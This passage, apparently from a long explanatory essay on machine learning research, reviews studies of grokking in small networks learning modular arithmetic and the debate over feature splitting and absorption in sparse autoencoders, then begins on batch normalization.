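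Regular patterns in the weights might have been a by-product of some other calculation, so Nanda and colleagues also tested their account by removing parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

They could then follow the circuit, the set of weights that carries out this calculation, during training. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the training and test loss hardly moved, but the network's answers on the training pairs depended more and more on the five frequencies. Only after that, up to about step 14,000, did weight decay remove what the network had memorized,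 and the test loss fell sharply. The circuit had therefore formed well before the test results improved. The jump in test performance also looks more dramatic when measured as accuracy than as loss.

An experiment at the University of Maryland, described in Quanta, fits this account. Researchers put random errors into the training answers. The network first memorized the errors along with everything else, but after grokking it gave correct answers even to the mislabeled training questions.

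### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda's team found much the same calculation in networks with other seeds, depths and moduli, but a modest change in design produced a different one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, used the method just described, which they call the clock. In the second, they held attention constant, which removed the network's easiest way of multiplying two inputs. This network still arranged the numbers in circles and learned to add, but it used a different method, which they call the pizza.

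The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum, much as a cut across a pizza picks out two opposite slices. But the distance of the midpoint from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this affects the score:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

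pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

If the two numbers lie opposite each other, the midpoint falls on the centre and does not determine a line for the network to use. On an ordinary clock face this happens with 1 and 7 and also with 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles can make up for the cases where one fails. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, it got 33% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91%. On each of the three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

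As the MIT team varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, the network switched abruptly between two methods, the clock and the pizza. According to Quanta, only about 40% of the methods found across many networks were versions of these two, and the team could not decipher the rest. Nanda and colleagues' account therefore holds for the network they analyzed and closely similar ones.

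The circles do appear elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that learned modular addition from pictures of numbers. The model also combined periodic features through trigonometric identities.

### Why generalization comes late

One explanation for the delay in grokking concerns the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) compared how training loss and test loss vary with this norm. Training loss is high when the norm is very small and low at all larger values (an L shape), while test loss is low only in a middle range (a U shape). A network that starts with large weights therefore soon fits the training data, but it generalizes only once weight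 decay has brought the norm down into that middle range. Liu and colleagues used this account to produce grokking with images, text and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. These results are good evidence for the explanation, although they do not show that networks used in practice start with weights that are too large.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesizes that only two families of circuits matter for the loss in modular addition, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing circuit needs smaller weights to do the same job, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. This would also explain the effect of dataset size, because a memorizing circuit has to store each extra example, while the generalizing circuit's trigonometric method stays the same.

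Another explanation is that grokking occurs when a network moves from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy phase, the network fits its training data using the features its random starting weights provide, which hardly change. In the rich phase, it develops features suited to the task, and only these work on new data. In principle, this transition doesn't require weight decay.

The last main explanation involves rounding. A network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score leads the others by about 17, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the example has almost no further influence on training. A network that has fitted its data may therefore stall, and weight decay may help simply by keeping the scores small. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena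 Are Equally Valuable*, credit Prieto and colleagues with identifying such instabilities and designing a more stable replacement for softmax.

These explanations are partly compatible, and different cases may have different causes. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data and has neither circuits nor learned features, so no explanation that relies on these can cover every case. They also produced grokking in arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs, which suggests that it can occur wherever a method has to unlearn something that doesn't harm its results on the training data.

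### A law for the delay

In 2026 several groups tried to calculate how long the delay should last. A very small model shows the idea they share. Suppose the right answer depends only on x₁, the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The training error then doesn't depend on w₂, which starts at a random value and spoils the predictions for new examples in which x₂ is not zero. Only weight decay changes w₂, multiplying it at each step by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, w₂ takes about 2,300 steps to shrink to a tenth of its starting value, and halving either η or λ doubles that time.

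In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) proved a general version of this for linear models, in which the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ). The delay measured in a modular-addition test followed that proportion almost exactly. Kim also lists what the theory leaves out, including the abrupt jump in accuracy, the learning of new features, and grokking without weight decay.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed a law for transformers:

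delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalizing. V is the sum of the squared weights, measured once when the network has memorized the data and again after it has grokked. γ is the fraction by which V shrinks per step, which should be proportional to ηλ. The paper reports 293 training runs in support of the law. The most informative set varies the weight decay, with ten seeds at each value. The paper also gives an adjusted delay, which is the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm. If the law is right, this should be the same in every row. The last column below multiplies the logarithm back in to show the result without that correction.

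| Weight decay (λ) | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking | ln(V_mem / V_post) | Adjusted delay | Delay × λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 625 | 1,210 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 530 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 447 | 1,070 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 434 | 990 |
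| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | about 0 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | – |

The adjusted delay falls by 31% as weight decay rises from 0.1 to 1.0, a difference of about four standard errors, which is too large to be explained by the random seeds. The uncorrected figures in the last column vary less, by a factor of 1.27 instead of 1.44. In these runs, then, the plain rule that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay fits better than the full law. Truong and colleagues attribute departures from the plain rule to stronger weight decay compressing the norm ratio, but in their table the logarithm of that ratio rises from 1.94 to 2.28.

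The runs with a weight decay of 0.01 provide little evidence either way, because they were stopped after 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that such weak regularization leaves no gap in the norm to drive grokking. Under the law, though, a tenth of the weight decay should make the delay about ten times as long, or some 120,000 steps. V had fallen from 14,686 to 11,877 and was still falling when the runs ended.

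The three successes at 2.0 are also hard to reconcile with one of the paper's theorems, under which a delay can occur only if the norm falls. These runs took more than 40,000 steps to grok at a setting where the average norm did not fall.

The other experiments give the law partial support. Across seven moduli and 49 runs, the predicted and measured delays correlated strongly (r = 0.91), but from the smallest modulus to the largest, the measured delay fell by 72% and the predicted delay by 40%. The law fits the learning-rate results less well. The learning rate multiplied by the grokking time should stay roughly constant, but this product rose sixfold as the rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.

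Truong and colleagues also make a mistake in interpreting γ. If every weight shrinks by 0.1% per step, the sum of the squared weights shrinks by 0.2%. They compare the measured figure, 0.14%, with 0.1% and conclude that their training method, AdamW (Adam with weight decay applied separately), speeds up the shrinkage. The correct comparison is with 0.2%, which means that something slows the shrinkage, presumably the updates that fit the training data.

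The law is still somewhat useful for forecasting. It predicted the remaining delay from measurements taken around the time of memorization with an average error of 35%, and overestimated it in 57 of 60 runs.

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derived a delay from the change from lazy to rich training. In their account, weight decay prevents a perfect fit, leaving small errors that are proportionally largest in the parts of the task that the current features represent badly. These errors strengthen the missing features until enough predictions on new data become correct. They trained more than 7,500 simple networks on a grid of learning rates (η) and weight decays (λ), and found that the delay depended on 1/(ηλ), as predicted.

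That agreement does not show which explanation is right because, as they point out, linear models with fixed features give the same timing. The better evidence for their account is that the features suited to modular addition kept developing after the networks had fitted their training data.

### Does grokking need weight decay?

Many people believe that grokking cannot happen without weight decay, and some experiments support this. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularization (measures that discourage overfitting). With less weight decay, they took much longer to grok.

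But the division run that made grokking famous used no weight decay. It took nearly a million steps, whereas Nanda's main experiment ran for 40,000. It also computed gradients from random batches instead of all the data, and the noise this adds may act as mild regularization. These experiments suggest that weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, often by enough to determine whether it happens before training stops.

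In October 2026 Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that grokking can occur with no weight decay at all. Their model sorts examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1:

prediction = u × v × x + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

The input x is the label multiplied by a small number ε, so it reveals the label, but its signal is weak. The d inputs z are pure noise. In a limited sample, some of the noise matches the labels by chance, and the model quickly learns these matches, so its accuracy is high on the training data but no better than guessing on new data. The useful weight is the product of u and v. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so if both start small, their product stays small for a long time.

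For n training examples and no weight decay, the time needed to reach a chosen test accuracy is approximately

time ≈ 1 / (2ε(1 − d/n)) × ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))]

Here θ stands for εuv, the contribution of the useful input, θ₀ is its starting value, and δ is the value it must reach. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs, ε = 0.01 and a target test accuracy of 95%, δ is 0.83. If θ₀ is 0.01, the wait is about 3,100 units of training time, and halving ε doubles the wait. In simulations with the same numbers of examples and inputs, test accuracy reached its target at about the predicted time.

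Too much weight decay has the opposite of its usual effect in this model. With ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 held test accuracy below 95% permanently, because it kept the useful weight small.

The theorem provides a counterexample, which shows that weight decay is not necessary for grokking in general. It is much weaker evidence about transformers, because its model is linear in its inputs and has more examples than noise inputs. The useful input is also present from the start, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct its features. Grokking has a looser meaning here too, since the noise alone can bring training accuracy to a high level but not to a perfect fit. However, Gning and Dohmatob cite three earlier groups who demonstrated grokking without regularization in other settings.

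### Outside the laboratory

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is one of several well-known effects that practitioners rarely encounter. Another is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger. A third is the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which every large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task equally well on its own, if it could be identified before training.

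They counted papers to show how much attention these effects receive. By June 2025, the three papers that introduced the effects had a combined 7,272 citations. At three leading conferences in 2024, 389 accepted papers contained at least one of the three names (149 at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR). These figures measure interest among researchers, not how often the effects occur in applications, and they include papers that mention a name only in passing.

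Jeffares and van der Schaar support this with the experimental record. Grokking has mostly appeared in small, artificial datasets, and it fades as the dataset grows. *Omnigrok* produced it with images and text, but did so by starting training with much larger weights than usual. Attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. They add that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, probably because normal training already includes enough regularization to suppress it. No one has turned lottery tickets into a practical method either, because finding one still requires training the large network first.

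They object to explanations that account for one odd effect and nothing else, but they still want researchers to study such effects and use them to test broader theories of training. Jeffares has also done this, as a coauthor of *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*.

The closest thing to a counterexample comes from Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues at Rice University, who changed the test instead of the training. According to Communications of the ACM, they altered test pictures from standard image collections, including CIFAR-10, in ways that people can't see but that mislead a network. Accuracy on these altered pictures improved long after the usual point, and the same happened with a language model tested on altered passages of Shakespeare. Nobody had seen grokking on the ordinary test pictures. This supports the narrower claim that a network's resistance to deliberate tampering can keep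 improving after its ordinary test score has levelled off.

Grokking is hard even to define in the pretraining of large language models, where an unexpected late improvement would matter most. In the arithmetic experiments, the network trains on a small dataset thousands of times and fits it completely. A large language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and its training loss never comes near zero. If its score on some test rises late in pretraining, new text may be the reason. To show grokking, researchers would have to find material the model had already memorized, then show that its answers to new questions of the same kind improved much later without further relevant text.

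The advice to keep training therefore has little support outside small datasets. Even with small datasets, adding data may be more efficient than training longer. In Power and colleagues' experiment with permutations, training on one more percentage point of the operation table cut the median training time before the model generalized by about 30%.

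## Does feature splitting reveal finer concepts or a flaw in the tool?

To find out what a network has learned, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into parts that a person can name. If they allow it more parts, narrow ones such as "algebra" and "geometry" tend to replace a broad one such as "mathematics", which is called feature splitting. The hopeful explanation in 2023 was that a larger SAE picks out finer concepts. That seems right for some splits, but SAE training also rewards splits that have nothing to do with the network's own concepts, and researchers can't tell from the SAE which kind a given split is.

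### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The positions in a list are called neurons, and the numbers are their activations. The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

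The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has neurons. A list of 512 activations is a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and each feature can have its own direction in that space. Only 512 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The overlaps cause some interference, which does little harm if few features are present at once.

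Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, points out that even perpendicular features produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. Bricken's team at Anthropic found another cause in a toy model with one on/off neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next word. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 (0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that mixes features. The team stopped trying to build networks with readable neurons and began analysing trained networks instead.

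### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activations x of one layer and rewrites them as a sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a direction of length 1 that the SAE learns, and b is a constant. The number f says how strongly that entry, or latent, fires on the current input. To compute it, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the activations and replaces any negative result with zero. The dictionary size m is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training minimizes

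loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ, which raises the loss when many latents are active at once. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than neurons could copy its input perfectly using meaningless directions. Researchers hope that with the penalty, the few active latents will be the features the network uses, but no term in the loss measures whether they are.

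Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k most active latents for each input.

### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activity and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. A team member scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median latent scored 12, and any score above 8 meant fairly interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not even guess what it represented.

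Their main example of splitting was base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the team decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 encoding ordinary text.

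The digit latent reflects a distinction that the model makes. Two digits in a row normally share a token in its input, so the token after a lone digit is unlikely to be another digit. The latent's effect on the model's predictions matches this pattern.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited size would find and which smaller dictionaries summarize. Choosing the dictionary size would then be like choosing the scale of a map. They wrote in the announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be "engineering rather than science".

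Two of their own observations fit this picture less well. Latents also merged as the dictionary grew, so the splits did not form a tree. The main latent for Arabic script failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", in five of the randomly chosen examples, where another Arabic-script latent fired instead.

### "Starts with S", except for "short"

A year later, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied such gaps systematically in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They needed a property whose correct value is always known, and chose the first letter of a word. They had Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, name the first letters of words, and recorded its activations. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property directly from the activations.

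In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which fired on every variant of "short", fired instead. Its direction matched the probe's S direction only a fifth as well as latent 6510's did, but it fired five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much S information. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but no significant effect once the team had removed its S component.

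The "short" latent had therefore replaced the general one for this word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They consider ordinary splitting less of a problem. Another SAE, for example, had one latent for words starting with a lowercase l and one for words starting with a capital L, and anyone who finds both can combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent looks complete and its exceptions follow no rule a person would guess.

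To measure how common absorption is, they collected all the latents that clearly helped to identify a letter, then looked for words where the probe was right but none of these latents fired. Such a word counts as absorbed if one other latent has a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right.

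They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in SAEs with fewer active latents and in those with larger dictionaries, whereas one would expect it to fall with size if larger dictionaries came steadily closer to the true features. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a different position in the text.

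### Why absorption pays

The sparsity penalty is enough to explain absorption. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short". Both have length 1, they are perpendicular, and c never occurs without p. When both are present, the activations are p + c, and the SAE can represent them in two ways:

separate latents: 1 × p + 1 × c, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2

one combined latent: √2 × (p + c)/√2, with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41

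Dividing by √2 gives the combined direction a length of 1, like all the others. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the combined latent has a lower sparsity penalty. The latent for p must now not fire whenever c is present, and the SAE can do this by subtracting c when it computes how strongly that latent should fire.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data in which p occurred in 25% of inputs and c in 5%. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.27. The SAE learned the absorbing solution, but when c occurred independently of p, it learned the two features separately. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Their proof gives the combined direction length √2, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. Fixing all lengths at 1 makes this reduction smaller but doesn't eliminate it. In a TopK SAE, the combined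 latent takes one of the k places, while separate latents take two.

A combined latent also fixes the ratio between p and c, but real features vary in strength. When the team varied the strength of p, the general latent fired weakly as a correction. Its activation was 0.22 when both features were at full strength and zero when p fell to 0.75.

The same arithmetic applies to unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so that only one fires and the penalty falls from 2 to √2. Even if the network represents colour and shape separately and has no concept of a blue square, an SAE with enough latents learns one. A larger dictionary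 can therefore produce narrower latents even if the network contains no finer concepts.

### Is there one correct list?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). To test whether SAEs are complete, they took eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information. They found latents of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. This partly supports the microscope view, since larger dictionaries capture new information as well as dividing up what smaller ones already cover.

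To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". According to Chanin and colleagues, the parts in an earlier version of this work included "starts with E", which is what absorption would produce. The second SAE has its own sparsity penalty and an arbitrary dictionary size, so its parts may not be atomic either. The experiment shows that latents can be divided, but it doesn't establish the right way to divide them. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

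The list also depends on the random seed. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their language model with different seeds and an SAE on each. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other SAE, compared with 0.46 for neurons, and they took this as a sign that the features exist beyond a single model. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose ran a stricter test, keeping the model and data fixed and changing only the SAE's seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% recurred across seeds. TopK SAEs, which were then among the best at reconstruction, depended more on the seed than the older design with a sparsity penalty.

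A few latents can be made to persist across training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE seven times, each time keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, and ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. But they froze part of each core and carried it into the next run, so the result is only weak evidence of how many latents would recur if nothing were carried over.

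How many latents recur also depends on what counts as the same latent. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish latents that point in the same direction, fire on the same inputs or have the same effect on the model's output. They prove that two latents can point in the same direction and never fire together, or point in perpendicular directions and always fire together.

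They also model splitting formally, with several latents sharing the original's direction and dividing its inputs among them. The similarity between each part's firing pattern and the original's is then the square root of the part's share of the original's squared activity. If a latent splits into equal halves, the similarity is 0.71, and for equal quarters it is 0.5. A researcher who requires 0.7 for a match would count the halves as the same feature and conclude that the quartered feature had vanished.

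Their alternative divides each latent's squared activity among the latents of the other dictionary to give the best overall match, so four latents that each match a quarter of a latent together account for all of it. In a corresponding model of absorption, the share assigned to the specific latent equals the fraction absorbed. Both results hold for small groups of latents considered alone, but in a full dictionary all the other latents can also receive part of these shares.

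### Features that are circles

SAEs also rely on an older belief, that every feature is a single direction. That belief survived an early challenge. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and needed a nonlinear probe to read the board from its activations. Neel Nanda then showed that a linear probe works if it classifies pieces by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by color.

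Joshua Engels and colleagues found stronger counterexamples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first released in 2024. In several language models, the days of the week and the months each lie in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither means much without the other. Two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use these circles to compute answers such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moving the activations around the circle changes the answer accordingly. The small networks that learned modular addition, described in the previous section, also arranged numbers in circles.

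Engels and colleagues found the circles by searching SAEs for groups of latents that belong together. An SAE can represent the seven days with seven latents, but a feature that varies continuously around a circle causes endless splitting. Suppose N evenly spaced latents cover the circle and only the nearest one fires. The average squared error is about π²/(3N²) of the squared radius, which is 5% for 8 latents and 1.3% for 16. Each doubling removes about three quarters of the remaining error, so a larger dictionary always reduces the error and splitting never produces a final set of true features.

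### The remedies of 2026

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues published in 2025 and named after Russian nesting dolls, is the design that newer remedies have to beat. In training, the first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, up to the full dictionary. A general latent in the first group must still activate on "short" even if a later group has a more specific latent for it, because the first group's reconstruction would otherwise be wrong.

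Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, blame absorption on the fact that the usual penalty treats each input separately. Their additional penalty looks at a whole batch. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch, and it adds the results for pairs of latents with similar directions. In a batch of 100 inputs with the frequencies from Chanin's toy data, p occurs alone 20 times and together with c 5 times:

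| | Usual penalty | Batch sum |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 = 7.2 |
| Full absorption | 20 + 5√2 = 27.1 | √20 + √10 = 7.6 |

The usual penalty favours absorption, whereas the batch sum favours separate latents but still allows partial absorption. In this example the batch sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the specific latent takes over a third of p's activity. To discourage the remaining overlap, C2R also multiplies the sum by the squared similarity of the two latents' directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues claim a theoretical guarantee only where absorption exceeds a threshold, which it did in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

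On Gemma 2 2B, C2R reduced splitting and absorption compared with the design it was built on, without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs showed even less of both but reconstructed the activations less accurately. C2R is therefore a better compromise for users who need accurate reconstruction, but neither method eliminates splitting or absorption.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE by allowing a latent to fire only if its assigned parent fires. It also requires both latents to point towards the narrower concept. Earlier researchers had called one latent the parent of another if it was active almost whenever the other was. By that rule, a latent for times of day and weekdays was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", merely because it fired faintly on political words.

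By this definition, Tree SAEs found many more parent–child pairs than other designs. In the main comparison on GPT-2 small, they performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and they had more dead latents, which never fire. The tree structure may itself be a limitation, because it gives each latent a single parent, while "short" could fit under words that start with S, adjectives or descriptions of size.

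Any such design may have a limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of examples. In a standard SAE with a penalty, a latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Splitting can help because requiring several latents to fire together can select a smaller region, but that region never has a hole in it. If the examples of one concept surround those of another, no number of latents firing together can pick out the outer concept alone. This can happen when a researcher wants all the cases of a general concept except those of a more specific concept it surrounds.

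All these comparisons use indirect measures, since nobody knows the true features of a real language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. One of them, a TopK SAE, recovered 43% of the features. The other three, including a Matryoshka SAE, recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

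The test was unusually hard because about 20 features were active at a time in only 100 dimensions, whereas the team's SAEs for Gemma used 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. The artificial features also occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy for the Matryoshka design to use. Even so, the results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

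### Testing the tool on a random network

A simple check on any interpretability tool is to run it on a network that has learned nothing. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some kinds of map changed, as they should. Others, including guided backpropagation, mostly showed edges in the picture. These maps looked much the same even after the layers closest to the answer had become random, so they can't have explained how the classifier decided.

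Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on their SAE in 2023. They shuffled the language model's weights and trained a new SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new SAE's latents fired on a single token, such as "file". The rest fired on parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, but the team could not make sense of these latents. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure.

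In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the test to larger models and used automated scoring, in which one language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict when it fires. SAEs for random and trained networks received similar scores. This result is compatible with the earlier one and casts more doubt on the scoring method than on SAEs. A latent that fires only on "file" is very easy to describe, so it scores well even though it shows only that the word was in the input.

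Korznikov and colleagues reversed the test by keeping the trained network and making parts of the SAE random. One version froze the directions of the latents at their random starting values, and another froze the weights that determine when each latent fires. A milder version let the directions move a little. These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the network's answers.

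The milder version still left plenty of room to learn. A direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter test. The results show that an SAE can score well on the standard measures without learning the directions of the network's features. They don't show that SAEs learn nothing, because in all three versions the rest of the SAE could still adapt to a real network.

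### Finding concepts and detecting them

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request not in its training data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations showed the same pattern, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards.

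SAEBench, a broader comparison, produced similar results. Martin-Linares and Ling summarize it as showing that simple classifiers trained on raw activations often match or beat those based on SAEs when labelled examples are available. The 2026 remedies have not overturned this. Jin and colleagues report that C2R beats several other SAE designs at removing a misleading association from a classifier and performs about as well as the Matryoshka design, but this result compares SAEs with each other, not with classifiers trained on raw activations.

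Researchers who still find SAEs useful mostly accept these results but want to use the tool for a different purpose. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts and poor for acting on known ones. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already have the concept in mind, and nobody would have thought to train one for base64 that contains ordinary text. Absorption matters less for discovery, because a latent that fails to activate on "short" still suggests that the model represents first letters. A researcher can then collect labelled words and train a probe, which will also reveal the words the latent misses.

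## How can a method work when the accepted explanation of it is wrong?

People can use a method without knowing why it works, so a wrong explanation can last as long as the method does. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering concepts after researchers had come to doubt the hopeful account of feature splitting. Batch normalization, a standard part of image networks since 2015, is a clearer case. Its inventors' explanation failed when other people tested it, but the method still worked just as well. The usual explanation of why language models often answer the same question differently, even with settings that should rule out chance, was similarly wrong. It started from a true fact about computer arithmetic but attributed the variation to the wrong part of the system.

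### What batch normalization computes

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), both then at Google, added a step that rescales the values inside a network during training. For each neuron, the step takes its values x over the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

y = γx̂ + β

The network learns γ and β, which can give the normalized values a different scale and centre. Suppose a neuron's values for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the earlier layers changes the original values to 20, 40, 60 and 80, the normalized values stay the same. After training, the network uses averages of the mean and standard deviation saved during training, so the result for one image no longer depends on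 the others in its batch.

The gains were large. A leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. As the earlier layers of a network learn, the distribution of their outputs changes, so the later layers have to keep adapting to different inputs. In their account, batch normalization makes those inputs more stable.

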